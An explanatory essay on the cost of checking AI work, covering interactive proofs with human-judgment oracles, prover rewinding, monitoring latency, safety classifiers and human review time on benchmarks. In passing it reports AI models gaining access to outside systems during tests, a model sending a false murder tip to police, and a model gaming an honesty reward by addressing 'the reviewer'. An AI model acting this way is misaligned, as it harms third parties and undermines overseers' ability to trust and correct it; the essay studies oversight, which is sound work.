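Freivalds' check and the classical interactive proofs need exactly defined tasks, which rules out computations that depend on human judgment. A proof system relativizes if its guarantees still hold when the computation consults an oracle, whatever the oracle answers. Debate relativizes, but only by assuming that one of the two debaters is truthful.

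Chen and colleagues describe a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, who proved that no efficient interactive proof with a single prover relativizes for every computation, meaning that none works for every computation that can consult an oracle, such as a human judge. Suppose exactly one of a contract's 1,000 passages is unacceptable, and a dishonest prover lies about that passage but reports the other 999 judgments truthfully. A verifier who asks a lawyer about 50 passages chosen at random has a 5 percent chance of catching the lie. The verifier can't infer the lawyer's opinion of the bad passage from the lawyer's opinions of the others. In a debate, the opponent would point to the bad passage.

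Chen and colleagues therefore restricted the problem to robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. To defend a false output, the prover must then lie about more than a fraction ε of the answers. If the verifier checks t of them at random, the probability that it misses every lie is at most

(1 − ε)ᵗ.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of answers in the whole computation. With ε = 0.3, checking 80 answers brings the probability below 2⁻⁴¹, whether the computation uses a thousand answers or a billion. But the number of checks needed rises roughly in proportion to 1/ε. Getting below 2⁻⁴¹ takes 2,828 checks when ε = 0.01 and 28,405 when ε = 0.001.

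Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural assumption for human judgment. People make mistakes, so a conclusion that depends on every answer being correct is unreliable. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer.

This kind of redundancy protects against careless people better than against a dishonest prover. If nine people judge each of the 1,000 passages, the prover can hide the bad passage by misreporting five of the nine answers about it. That is 0.06 percent of all 9,000 answers, down from 0.1 percent when each passage was judged once. The conclusion still depends just as much on one passage. The assumption is much better suited to asking whether most of a large set of studies support a drug than to searching for a single fatal flaw.

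### Checking the questions as well as the answers

The prover claims that the computation made certain oracle queries and received certain answers. The verifier can spot-check an answer with one oracle query, but it must also make sure that the prover reported the right query and combined the answers correctly. For this, Chen and colleagues use proofs of proximity, in which the verifier reads a few places in a long input and rejects unless the input is close to one that would make the claim true.

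An ordinary interactive proof can confirm the questions when none of them depends on an earlier answer. If some do, the verifier has to work backwards through the levels of dependence. A dishonest prover could then change its answers between levels, since many slightly different sets of earlier answers might pass the looser test. The prover therefore has to send a checksum of the answers at every level before the questioning starts, and each later proof must agree with those checksums.

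In the simpler case, ignoring logarithmic factors and the factor that sets the miss rate, the verifier's running time is proportional to

εℓD + 1/ε + n,

where ℓ is the number of oracle queries in the full computation, D is the depth of the circuit (the longest chain of gates from input to output) and n is the length of the input. The first term is a problem. With a million queries, a depth of 100 and ε = 0.3, it comes to 30 million steps, far more than the number of queries the verifier was trying to avoid. The protocol saves human judgments but not arithmetic.

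The verifier can trade steps for oracle queries, because a computation that tolerates 30 percent of wrong answers also tolerates 0.01 percent. If the verifier sets ε to 0.0001 in the same example, the first two terms fall to about 10,000 steps each, but the number of oracle queries rises to about 10,000. That might be acceptable if the oracle is a cheap classifier, but if the verifier relies on lawyers, the 30 million steps would be preferable. Adding steps and queries into one total would hide this choice.

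Chen and colleagues also gave two protocols that avoid the first term. One works for robust computations and makes about 1/ε queries, but is secure only against provers with limited computing power. The other makes a single oracle query and needs no robustness, but requires an oracle that a low-degree polynomial can represent. A database can be converted into this form, but there is no known way to convert human judgment.

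### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues removed the dependence on ℓ and D without restricting the prover's computing power. Their method relies on the overseer controlling the computer that runs the AI model, which is usually the case. The overseer can save the model's state, ask a question, then restore the saved state and ask a different question, and the model will have no memory of the first.

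In many efficient proof systems, the prover writes a very long string and the verifier reads only a few symbols of it. Sending the whole string would take a lot of communication, but if the verifier asked for the symbols one at a time, a dishonest prover could adjust each answer to fit the earlier ones. Rewinding the prover before each question prevents this, so its answers are as fixed as if it had written the string down. For robust computations, after a one-time reading of the circuit, the verifier's time depends only on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. The prover's time grows in proportion to the size of the computation.

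The guarantee fails if the model can keep notes somewhere the verifier does not rewind. An AI agent with access to an outside server would have to lose that access during questioning.

To measure the costs, Guan and colleagues used a judge from the first debate experiment, a classifier that predicts a handwritten digit from six visible pixels and is right about 59 percent of the time. Their computation runs the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and reports whether a majority of its predictions match a proposed digit. Each view takes one oracle gate, the part of the circuit that calls the classifier. They ran the protocol on 50 images at sizes from 2⁸ to 2²⁶ views, with a miss rate below 2⁻⁴⁰ (a few images lacked enough distinct views for the largest sizes). Direct evaluation means running the classifier on every view and counting the matching predictions.

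| Oracle gates | Verifier's oracle queries | Time for direct evaluation | Verifier's time, as a multiple of direct evaluation | Prover's time, as a multiple of direct evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ (256) | 76 | 0.064 microseconds | 6,976 | 4,809 |
| 2¹⁶ (65,536) | 76 | 14.9 microseconds | 46.2 | 117 |
| 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 76 | 238 microseconds | 3.97 | 64.8 |
| 2²² (about 4 million) | 76 | 953 microseconds | 1.17 | 60.9 |
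| 2²⁴ (about 17 million) | 78 | 3.83 milliseconds | 0.39 | 59.2 |
| 2²⁶ (about 67 million) | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 | 58.8 |

All the figures are medians. Across the ten sizes that Guan and colleagues tested, the number of queries stayed between 74 and 80 because robustness stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. At the largest size, the verifier made about 840,000 times fewer queries than direct evaluation.

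The verifier saves oracle queries at every size in the table, but it doesn't save time until the circuit has somewhere between 2²² and 2²⁴ gates. Over the whole range, the ratio of verifier time to direct evaluation time fell from 6,976 to 0.12 because direct evaluation got slower. The verifier's time rose from 0.45 to 1.9 milliseconds.

Neither comparison includes the prover's running time. From about a million gates on, the prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation, and this ratio was no longer falling much. If the same organisation pays for both computers, direct evaluation is cheaper at every size. At the largest size, the verifier saves less than 14 milliseconds, while the prover takes 0.9 seconds.

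### Which of these numbers carries over

Guan and colleagues argue that the query counts are "the measure that transfers" to real oversight. They had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so each query was a table lookup that took about 0.23 nanoseconds. In the intended use, each query would require running a large model or consulting a person, which would take far longer than everything else in the protocol.

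A small calculation supports them. Suppose each query took one millisecond. Direct evaluation of the 256-gate circuit, the smallest size, would take 256 milliseconds, and the verifier would take about 76. At the largest size, direct evaluation would take more than 18 hours. The prover would make the same queries as direct evaluation and then spend about one extra second on arithmetic, so its overhead would shrink from nearly 60 times the direct evaluation time to about a thousandth of one percent of it. Slower queries would thus make the verifier faster than direct evaluation at every size up to 2²² gates, where it had been slower, without changing the query counts.

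But the figure of 76 applies to computations with a robustness of about 0.31 and a miss rate of 2⁻⁴⁰. Guan and colleagues chose images whose smallest circuits had a robustness of at least 1/8, so the experiment doesn't show how common such robustness is. At a robustness of 0.01, the verifier would need thousands of queries and would save nothing on a computation with 1,000 gates. The formula for the number of queries carries over to other tasks, but anyone who uses it still has to find out how robust the task is.

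People are also less consistent than a classifier. The protocol assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, and the verifier rejects the work if any sampled answer is wrong. When the oracle is a person, the prover has to predict most of the answers, because the scheme is meant to avoid millions of human judgments. If its predictions differed from the person's answers 2 percent of the time, correct work would pass all 76 checks only about one time in five. The verifier could accept work with a few mismatches, because 2 percent is far below the 30 percent that a false output would require. But it would then need more queries to keep the same miss rate.

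Guan and colleagues point out that the verifier could estimate a majority without a prover by sampling about as many views as it checks in the protocol. The experiment therefore measures the protocol's overhead on a task that doesn't need it. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the oracle's answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, but the experiment included neither kind of computation.

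The protocol may also need more resources in real use, for two reasons. Saving and restoring the prover counts as no work in the protocol, but each restoration of a real model copies its state, and the verifier restores the prover before every query. An operation count leaves this out unless it includes copying as an operation. The implementation also stores the proof in a layout that makes the verifier's time grow with the square root of the computation's size, whereas in the theorem it grows as a power of a logarithm.

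The square-root term has had little effect on the verifier's time so far. When the computation became four times as large, that time rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3, because fixed overhead still made up most of it. Eventually the square-root term would dominate, and the verifier's time would double with each fourfold increase in the computation. The time for direct evaluation would quadruple, so the verifier's advantage would keep growing, though more slowly than the theorem allows. The fast provers in use today rely on a different encoding from the one in the theorem, and the version whose time grows strictly in proportion to the computation has not been implemented.

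The majority circuit consists of identical blocks, so the verifier could also skip a set-up step and work from one block instead of reading the whole circuit. For an irregular circuit, the verifier would have to read every gate once in advance, which takes about as many steps as evaluating the circuit, not counting the oracle queries. That only makes sense if the verifier will use the same circuit many times.

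### When the verifier cannot rewind

A company that buys answers from another company's AI model cannot rewind the seller's computer. The usual solution is a SNARG, a short cryptographic proof that anyone can check later without questioning the prover. Blockchains already use them. In a SNARG, the prover must first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its long string, to prevent it from changing the string after seeing the verifier's choices.

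Guan and colleagues measured what this adds by comparing two versions of Flock, a fast recent system for proving that someone computed the hash function BLAKE3 correctly. (A hash function turns data into a short fingerprint.) The standard version is a SNARG, and the other uses rewinding. Rewinding roughly halved the prover's time at every size. For 2⁸ hash steps, the time fell from 89.9 to 46.7 milliseconds, and for 2²⁰ steps, about a million, it fell from 19.8 to 10.6 seconds.

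Fixed overhead also matters much more on small tasks. The SNARG prover spent about 350 microseconds per hash step in the smallest batch and 19 in the largest. Computing one step directly takes about 800 simple operations on 32-bit numbers, which a processor core can do in well under a microsecond. So even in the largest batch and with rewinding, the prover took more than ten times as long as the hashing itself would.

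Part of the saving came from a weaker security requirement. A dishonest SNARG prover can retry in private until it gets a set of checks it happens to pass, so the chance that false work passes depends on how many operations the prover can perform. Flock's designers therefore aimed to make cheating take about 2¹²⁸ units of work. A prover under rewinding gets only one attempt per run, which the verifier sees, and Guan and colleagues considered a miss rate of about 2⁻⁴² sufficient.

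It also depends on whether the cheater knows a faster method than the designers did. Guan and colleagues cite AI-generated arguments, released in October 2026, against the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. If correct, those arguments lead to a faster algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, which much of today's cryptography relies on. Guan and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer oversight protocols that need no cryptographic assumptions. Ready-made SNARGs also cannot handle a computation that consults an outside oracle, so they cannot be used for tasks where the overseer needs human judgment.

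## The case for wall-clock time, and the delays of monitoring and dispute

An operation count is the same whether 76 human judgments all arrive this morning or arrive one a day for eleven weeks, but the difference matters a great deal to someone waiting to act on the verdict. Suppose an AI agent is about to delete a company's customer records. A reviewer who objects within a minute can save the records if the agent has to wait for approval, but an objection the next day is too late, even if the review was free.

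Wall-clock time differs from the other measures because a check can have a deadline. An overseer who spends too much money or labour on one check can save on the next, but finishing the next check early does not make up for a missed deadline. Let T be the time between the moment an agent proposes an action and the moment its harm becomes irreversible. A check prevents the harm only if its latency is less than T.

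The doing cost, D, doesn't appear in this condition. A one-hour check of a month's work takes far less time than the work, but it comes too late if the harm sets in after ten minutes. A three-second check of a one-second action takes longer than the action but can still prevent the harm. The overseer can also lengthen T instead of speeding up the check, for example by making the agent wait or keeping a backup.

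### Why more checkers don't make a check faster

Extra reviewers shorten the time work spends in a queue, but not the review itself. Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 actions an hour and each review takes six minutes. One reviewer finishes ten an hour, so the company needs at least 100 reviewers. With 50, the backlog grows by 500 actions every hour. With slightly more than 100, the backlog disappears, but each review still takes six minutes. An agent that needs approval for 100 actions in a row therefore waits ten hours, however many reviewers the company adds.

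Several people can finish a single check sooner if its parts are independent, as when ten lawyers each read 20 pages of a contract. Extra people could not speed up the prime-counting debate this way, because Bob cannot choose a half in the second round until Alice has split the half he chose in the first. A check takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, however many people work on it.

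Too little throughput can halt the work itself. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments, the practice tasks on which a model learns, faster than it could vet them, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Automated tools flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to decide each case. In April the company froze all changes for about a month while it rebuilt the process. During that time it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems.

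The AI researcher Jason Wei treats latency and throughput as separate requirements in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He lists five properties that make it easy to train AI on a task. Two concern time: a check takes no more than a few seconds, and many checks can run at once. The others are that people agree on what a good solution is, that the check tracks quality closely, and that it can rank solutions.

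Wei's limit of a few seconds applies however long the task took. One of his examples is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but would take years to test. Recruiting more volunteers would make the result more precise, but it wouldn't arrive any sooner. Preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases can make a slow check quick by moving the time into the set-up cost, S.

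He is writing about training, where speed matters because a model learns more from more rounds of feedback. A late verdict mostly slows learning during training, but outside training it may arrive after the damage is done. His two criteria about time therefore matter at least as much for monitoring, although the acceptable delay depends on the action and may be much longer than a few seconds.

### Before the action, beside it, or afterwards

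A blocking check runs before the action. After Claude models gained access to outsiders' computer systems during security tests, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But harmless actions have to wait for the check too.

A monitor can also run alongside the agent while the agent keeps working. When outside organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models without the usual safeguards, Anthropic asks them to monitor each model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and to end the run if the model goes out of bounds. This kind of monitor need not slow the agent down, but some actions take effect before the monitor has checked them. If it runs 30 seconds behind an agent that acts every five seconds, the agent will complete a bad action and five more before the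 monitor can stop it.

Reviews done after a test can take as long as necessary. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts after the tests ended, so transcripts outside the sample never received a verdict.

Anthropic's search for further incidents processed transcripts quickly, but one incident went unnoticed for months. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents by the end of July. The scan missed a group of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which was discovered in August, about seven months after it happened. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts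 it flagged. The results came out on September 9, so the wider search covered at least 12 million transcripts a day on average.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved killing, though it had none. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

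*Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police department called the delay "unacceptable".

A different check had already limited the harm: the tip was marked as spam, so it never reached the police centre that vets such information. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The police agreed that their safeguards had limited the impact but did not think this made the incident less serious.

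A blocking check would have stopped the submission, but a slower one might also have been good enough. A false tip does most of its damage once detectives start to follow it, so a review that afternoon and a call to the police could have prevented that damage. A review 72 days later could have done so only if nobody had acted on the tip by then. Anthropic has since switched off internet access for all its internal testing until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. Pausing an activity until a better check is ready is another way to meet the deadline for review.

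Lateness matters much less when somebody can undo the work. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had started writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and had found ways to game a reward for honesty. The company changed the environments and went back to a saved copy from before the model had learned this, so catching the problem late meant losing three days of training. The strongest argument for wall-clock time applies to actions that nobody can take back, but many things AI systems do, such as drafting a document or changing code in a test copy, are reversible.

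### Compute is not delay

Anthropic trains safety classifiers to recognise dangerous requests and answers, such as those about chemical weapons. It reports their overhead in compute, the amount of calculation they need. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), one classifier for requests and one for answers together added 23.7 percent to the compute of running the model they guarded.

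In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a later system that needs much less computation. It screens every exchange with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. The system sends an exchange to a separate classifier only if the probe flags it, which happened for about 5.5 percent of exchanges in a month-long trial on real traffic.

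The whole system uses 3.5 percent of the compute of the previous classifiers, which is easy to misread as 3.5 percent of the model's own compute. If the previous classifiers added about 23.7 percent to the model's compute, the new system adds about 0.8 percent. (This is a rough figure, since the two papers guarded different models.)

None of these percentages measures delay. A classifier that runs on its own chips alongside the model can add a quarter to the compute without delaying any answers, while one that has to approve each request before the model starts can delay every answer even if it uses very little compute. In the two-stage system, any wait for the second classifier would affect only the 5.5 percent of exchanges that reach it. The system flagged only 0.05 percent of the traffic for refusal, so about 99 in 100 of those exchanges would have been delayed and then allowed.

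When a model shows its answer word by word, the classifier has to check the text as it is written, and a flag blocks only what follows. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not stop an answer, which probably means that harmful text also has to continue for a moment before the score rises. In their tests on recorded attacks, they counted a flag anywhere in the answer as a successful defence, even though a late flag doesn't help if the reader already has the harmful instructions. They noted that this way of counting may understate how often attacks succeed.

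Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured both operations and seconds for two kinds of verifier on competition mathematics. The scoring verifier is a small model that reads each answer once and gives it a number. The reasoning verifier is a much larger model that writes out an argument before giving a verdict, as a language-model monitor might. All times are averages on a single graphics processor.

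| Number of answers | Seconds to write them | Seconds to check with the scoring verifier | Seconds to check each twice with the reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 0.05 | 552 |
| 4 | 288 | 0.21 | 657 |
| 8 | 448 | 0.42 | 993 |
| 32 | 1,434 | 1.66 | 3,424 |
| 128 | 5,514 | 6.65 | 13,161 |

Writing 128 answers together raises throughput from about 13 answers an hour to about 84, but the batch takes 92 minutes, while a single answer takes under five.

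The scoring verifier checks 32 answers with 2.0 percent of the operations used to write them but in only 0.1 percent of the time, because a model can read all the tokens of a finished text at once but has to write them one at a time. The reasoning verifier also has to write, and checking each answer once takes over 50 percent more operations than writing the answers did.

Operations and seconds agree that the scoring verifier is far cheaper. They disagree when the alternative to the reasoning verifier is to solve the problem again several times and take the most common answer. From Montgomery and colleagues' averages, writing eight answers takes about 5.0 × 10¹⁵ operations and 448 seconds. Writing one answer and having the reasoning verifier check it twice takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁵ operations and 825 seconds. The vote needs nearly twice as many operations but finishes in little more than half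 the time, because the model can write its eight answers side by side, whereas the reasoning verifier cannot start until it has an answer to check. (The two methods won't make the same mistakes, so this compares only their costs.)

### One step to settle a dispute, and a week to wait

Some blockchains already settle disagreements much as a debate does. The blockchain Ethereum is expensive to compute on because thousands of machines repeat every step, so Arbitrum, a network built on top of it, runs transactions elsewhere and posts the transaction data and the claimed result to Ethereum. Anyone can rerun the transactions from that data and, if they get a different result, put up a deposit and dispute the claim. The two sides then repeatedly divide the computation and move to a part they disagree on, as Alice and Bob do when they count primes. When a single machine instruction remains, a program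 on Ethereum executes it, and the side that was wrong loses its deposit.

If the sides halve the disputed computation each round, a dispute over a trillion instructions takes about 40 rounds, and Ethereum executes one instruction instead of a trillion. If nobody disputes the claim, Ethereum executes none.

This kind of dispute is slow in elapsed time. When Arbitrum adopted its current dispute protocol, BoLD, in February 2025, the challenge window was about 6.4 days. Users who withdraw money to Ethereum by the standard route have to wait that long even if nobody objects, and a dispute can roughly double the wait. Optimism, a competing network, introduced a similar dispute game in 2024 that gives each side 3.5 days on a chess-style clock.

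The week-long window is longer than forty rounds of computation require because a claim goes through if nobody objects, and the lack of an objection is good evidence only when an honest objector has had time to make one. An attacker might try to keep the objection off the blockchain for hours or days, and an honest participant's software might fail at the wrong moment. Faster computers would therefore do little to shorten the window.

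The delay is tolerable because the money stays locked until the window closes, and the designers have made T longer than the check takes. The delay hardly affects throughput, since any number of withdrawals can wait at the same time. Users in a hurry can pay an intermediary who hands over the money immediately and waits out the window instead. The intermediary can verify the claim by rerunning the transactions, but that means doing the full computation that Ethereum avoided.

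An overseer could treat an AI system's payments or software changes in the same way, holding them for a week so that other AI systems can object. It could also hold a false tip to the police in an outbox. The method is much less suitable for an agent whose next action depends on the result of the last, because a week's delay at each of 100 steps adds up to nearly two years.

### Twenty hours against 385

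Time comparisons often mix different kinds of hours. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) tested whether language models can do the main stages of a systematic review, in which researchers search the literature on a question and extract the relevant data. For an average disease, the system took 20 hours to screen 9,132 articles by title and abstract, read 1,102 in full and extract data from 395. The researchers estimated that people would need 385 hours of labour for the same stages.

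They report the gain as both 19.3-fold and 58-fold. The first figure is 385 divided by 20, and a caption labels it a wall-clock speed-up. But the 385 hours are labour, and would equal elapsed time only if one person worked day and night for 16 days. The second figure compares 48.1 eight-hour working days with 0.83 of a calendar day, because the machine's 20 hours can run overnight. That is closer to a comparison of elapsed time, but it still assumes one reviewer who works every day. If that reviewer took weekends off, the same 385 hours of labour would take about 67 calendar days, and the gain would be about 81-fold. If five reviewers divided those hours evenly, they would finish in 9.6 working days, and the gain would fall below 12-fold.

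Neither ratio includes checking the machine's work. Epidemiologists examined a sample of the mathematical models of disease spread that the machine had picked out and judged only 40 percent of them relevant. The researchers say the gains depend on quality and recommend that people review the output.

Suppose that review took one expert 100 hours, a number invented for illustration. The labour saved would fall from 385 hours to 285. The whole process would take about 13 days, with less than one day of machine time, so a machine ten times as fast would save only about 18 hours.

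## The case for human-hours

A faster machine would save little in that example because a person does most of the remaining work. Oversight schemes are mainly meant to reduce that person's share. Debate and rewinding both give AI systems extra work so that a person has less to read or decide. An overseer can rent more computers in minutes, but training another contract lawyer takes years.

Theorists count oracle queries for the same reason, as the title *Debate is efficient with your time* suggests. If people had unlimited time, an overseer could have them answer all 67 million questions in Guan and colleagues' largest test and would not need a protocol that requires only 80.

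### Better oversight from the same hours

Shlegeris's view of oversight as a quantitative problem leads directly to measuring human-hours. Suppose an AI system writes a bug fix for a company, tests it and submits it. A reviewer has to decide how good the fix is and whether it opens a security hole, which means understanding the relevant part of the program, the tests and the purpose of the change. The reviewer doesn't need to know the best possible fix. A competent programmer could usually reach a sound verdict in a week, but a company whose AI systems submit a thousand changes a day can't spend a week of a programmer's time on each.

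The time allowed for each change determines which problems a reviewer can find. Ten minutes might be enough to notice a missing test, while a carefully hidden flaw might take two days to find. A scheme improves oversight if it lets people find subtler problems in the same time, or the same problems in less time.

Measuring cost in human-hours sets a demanding standard, because a scheme must outperform unaided reviewers who are given the same number of hours. If a scheme lowers the miss rate from 20 percent to 5 percent but triples the hours, it is an improvement only if unaided reviewers with three times as long would still miss more than 5 percent.

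The view also affects how much time an overseer should spend on each judgment. Ten thousand hours of labour are enough for 100,000 judgments of six minutes each or 1,000 of ten hours each. Shlegeris suggested that if larger models learn from fewer examples, it might be best to train them on far fewer and far more expensive judgments. V would then rise, even though the total hours stayed the same.

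Some actions might be so subtle that judging one would take more than the whole project's budget. It then makes no difference whether people could judge the action with a larger budget or could never judge it. Shlegeris expected such actions to matter less for the first AI systems with transformative effects, which he thought would not be much smarter than people.

Researchers can hold human-hours fixed in an experiment, as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) demonstrates for research work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models and gave each person eight hours of active human time to make a program for training a model run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold gain. The pilot had no group without AI, but the same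 design would suit oversight. Researchers could give reviewers the same number of hours with and without a debate, and count the errors each group missed.

### Doing and reviewing the same work

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) has figures for how long professionals take to do a task and to review someone else's attempt. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation ranked unlabeled work by people and models.

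The professionals reported how long each task took, and several reviewers checked those reports. The average was 404 minutes, or $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated review time from software records of how long graders spent on a task the first time they saw it. The average was 109 minutes, or $86. In human-hours, D is 404 minutes and V is 109, so checking a task takes 27 percent as long as doing it.

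GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task and cost about 76 cents, which made it 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than the expert. These ratios include no human time for the model's work. Suppose instead that an expert reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task from scratch. GPT-5's win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders preferred its work to the expert's, was 39 percent. The expected time is then

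4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes,

which is 1.12 times faster than 404. The same calculation in dollars gives about $307, or 1.18 times cheaper. On a task that fills most of a working day, the expert saves 44 minutes.

Patwardhan and colleagues also considered an expert who keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough. A figure below 1 in the table means a loss.

| Model | Win rate | Speed, model alone | Speed, one attempt | Speed, repeated attempts | Cost saving, model alone | Cost saving, one attempt | Cost saving, repeated attempts |
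|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× | 5,172× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1,265× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× | 480× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× | 474× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

GPT-4o was the fastest model, but it was the only one that would slow experts down. An expert who tried it once would need about 464 minutes on average, an hour more than without it. An expert who kept trying until it succeeded would need more than 14 hours, because GPT-4o succeeds one time in eight and the expert would have to review eight attempts on average.

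### When review saves time

The inequality V < D leaves out what happens to rejected work. If w is the probability that the work is good enough, and the expert redoes everything that isn't, a single attempt saves human-hours when

V + (1 − w)D < D, which is the same as V/D < w.

The success rate has to exceed the ratio of checking time to doing time, which is 27 percent on GDPval. GPT-4o's success rate was far below that, and o4-mini's was barely above it.

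The same formula gives a limit on how much even a perfect model could save. If w is 1, the expert never redoes anything but still spends 109 minutes on review, so the gain is 404/109, or about 3.7. Including GPT-5's own running time lowers this to about 3.6, as Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculated. With a success rate of 80 percent, the gain is

404 / (109 + 0.2 × 404) ≈ 2.1.

Success rates on GDPval rose quickly after the first results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), which counts ties with the expert as successes, gives rates of 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 83.0 percent for GPT-5.4 and 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Patwardhan and colleagues define their rate as wins only, but their 39.0 percent for GPT-5 probably includes ties too, since CoinGeek reported 38.8 percent with ties included.

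At 84.9 percent, the formula gives a gain of about 2.4. Eliminating all the remaining failures would raise the gain to 3.7. Halving the review time instead would raise it to 3.5 and would also double the limit. As models improve, review makes up a growing share of the remaining human work, and debate and similar schemes are designed to reduce it. If a scheme cut review from 109 minutes to ten without missing more errors, the gain at 84.9 percent would be about 5.7.

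Newer models are harder to put into the formula. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) gives no success rate against human experts for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. It gives an Elo rating on GDPval-AA v2, a version of the benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, rated 254 points above GPT-5.5, so on the standard Elo scale its work would win about four in five comparisons with GPT-5.5's. Newer models don't always rate higher, since Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol.

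Success rates are much lower on some other kinds of work. Human Progress' *A significant increase in digital labor automation* reproduces results from a benchmark of freelance projects, in which people judge whether an AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1 percent of projects and GPT-5.5 on 6.3 percent. With GPT-5.5, a client would save time only if review took less than 6.3 percent of the time needed to do the project, which is under two hours for a 30-hour project.

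Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models scored 65 percent on average. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the group's standard for an employee. Epoch's tasks require the model to gather context for itself, unlike GDPval's, which come with full instructions.

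### How far to trust 404 and 109

The ceiling of 3.7 depends on two uncertain averages. Graders spent their 109 minutes ranking at least two pieces of work and writing detailed justifications, so reviewing a single draft might take less time. Review may also get faster as people become familiar with a task. But the graders did not have to sign off on the work or answer for errors they missed. Two experts agreed on only 71 percent of comparisons, so a 109-minute review doesn't produce a very reliable verdict.

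The time it takes to do the tasks is even less certain. Elsewhere in their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues put the average for the same 220 tasks at 9.49 hours (569 minutes), which would make the ceiling 5.2.

The assumption that an expert redoes all rejected work from scratch is probably too pessimistic. When Patwardhan and colleagues had experts look again at GPT-5 work that had lost a comparison, the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and about 29 percent of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only that share of the losing work, GPT-5's gain would be about 2.2 instead of 1.12. Lijo treats the effort of fixing rejected work as unknown, anywhere from none to a full redo, and concludes that GPT-5's gain on one attempt lies between 1.12 and 3.56.

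The formula also leaves out the time it takes to write instructions, which favours the model. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42 percent of their length, GPT-5 did worse, largely because it struggled to work out the missing context. An expert who spent an hour writing full instructions would lose more time than the 44 minutes GPT-5 saved. But the formula also omits the time somebody would normally spend reviewing the expert's own work, which makes the unaided expert look faster than they would be in a real office.

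### People judging with AI help

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* reports an experiment in which people chatted with an unreliable AI assistant to answer questions from exams and from a reading test with a time limit. They did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it, an early sign that people can get useful help from a source they can't fully trust. The quantitative standard, though, compares a gain in accuracy with what the same people could achieve unaided in the same number of minutes.

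Lijo reports both minutes and accuracy from a trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. The trial used GPT-4, so its results describe a much older generation of AI. Business consultants worked on a task that the researchers chose because the model handled it badly.

| Group | Average minutes | Correct answers | Minutes per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 | 84.5% | 44.6 |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 70.6% | 43.8 |
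| GPT-4 with an overview of prompting | 26.2 | 60.0% | 43.7 |

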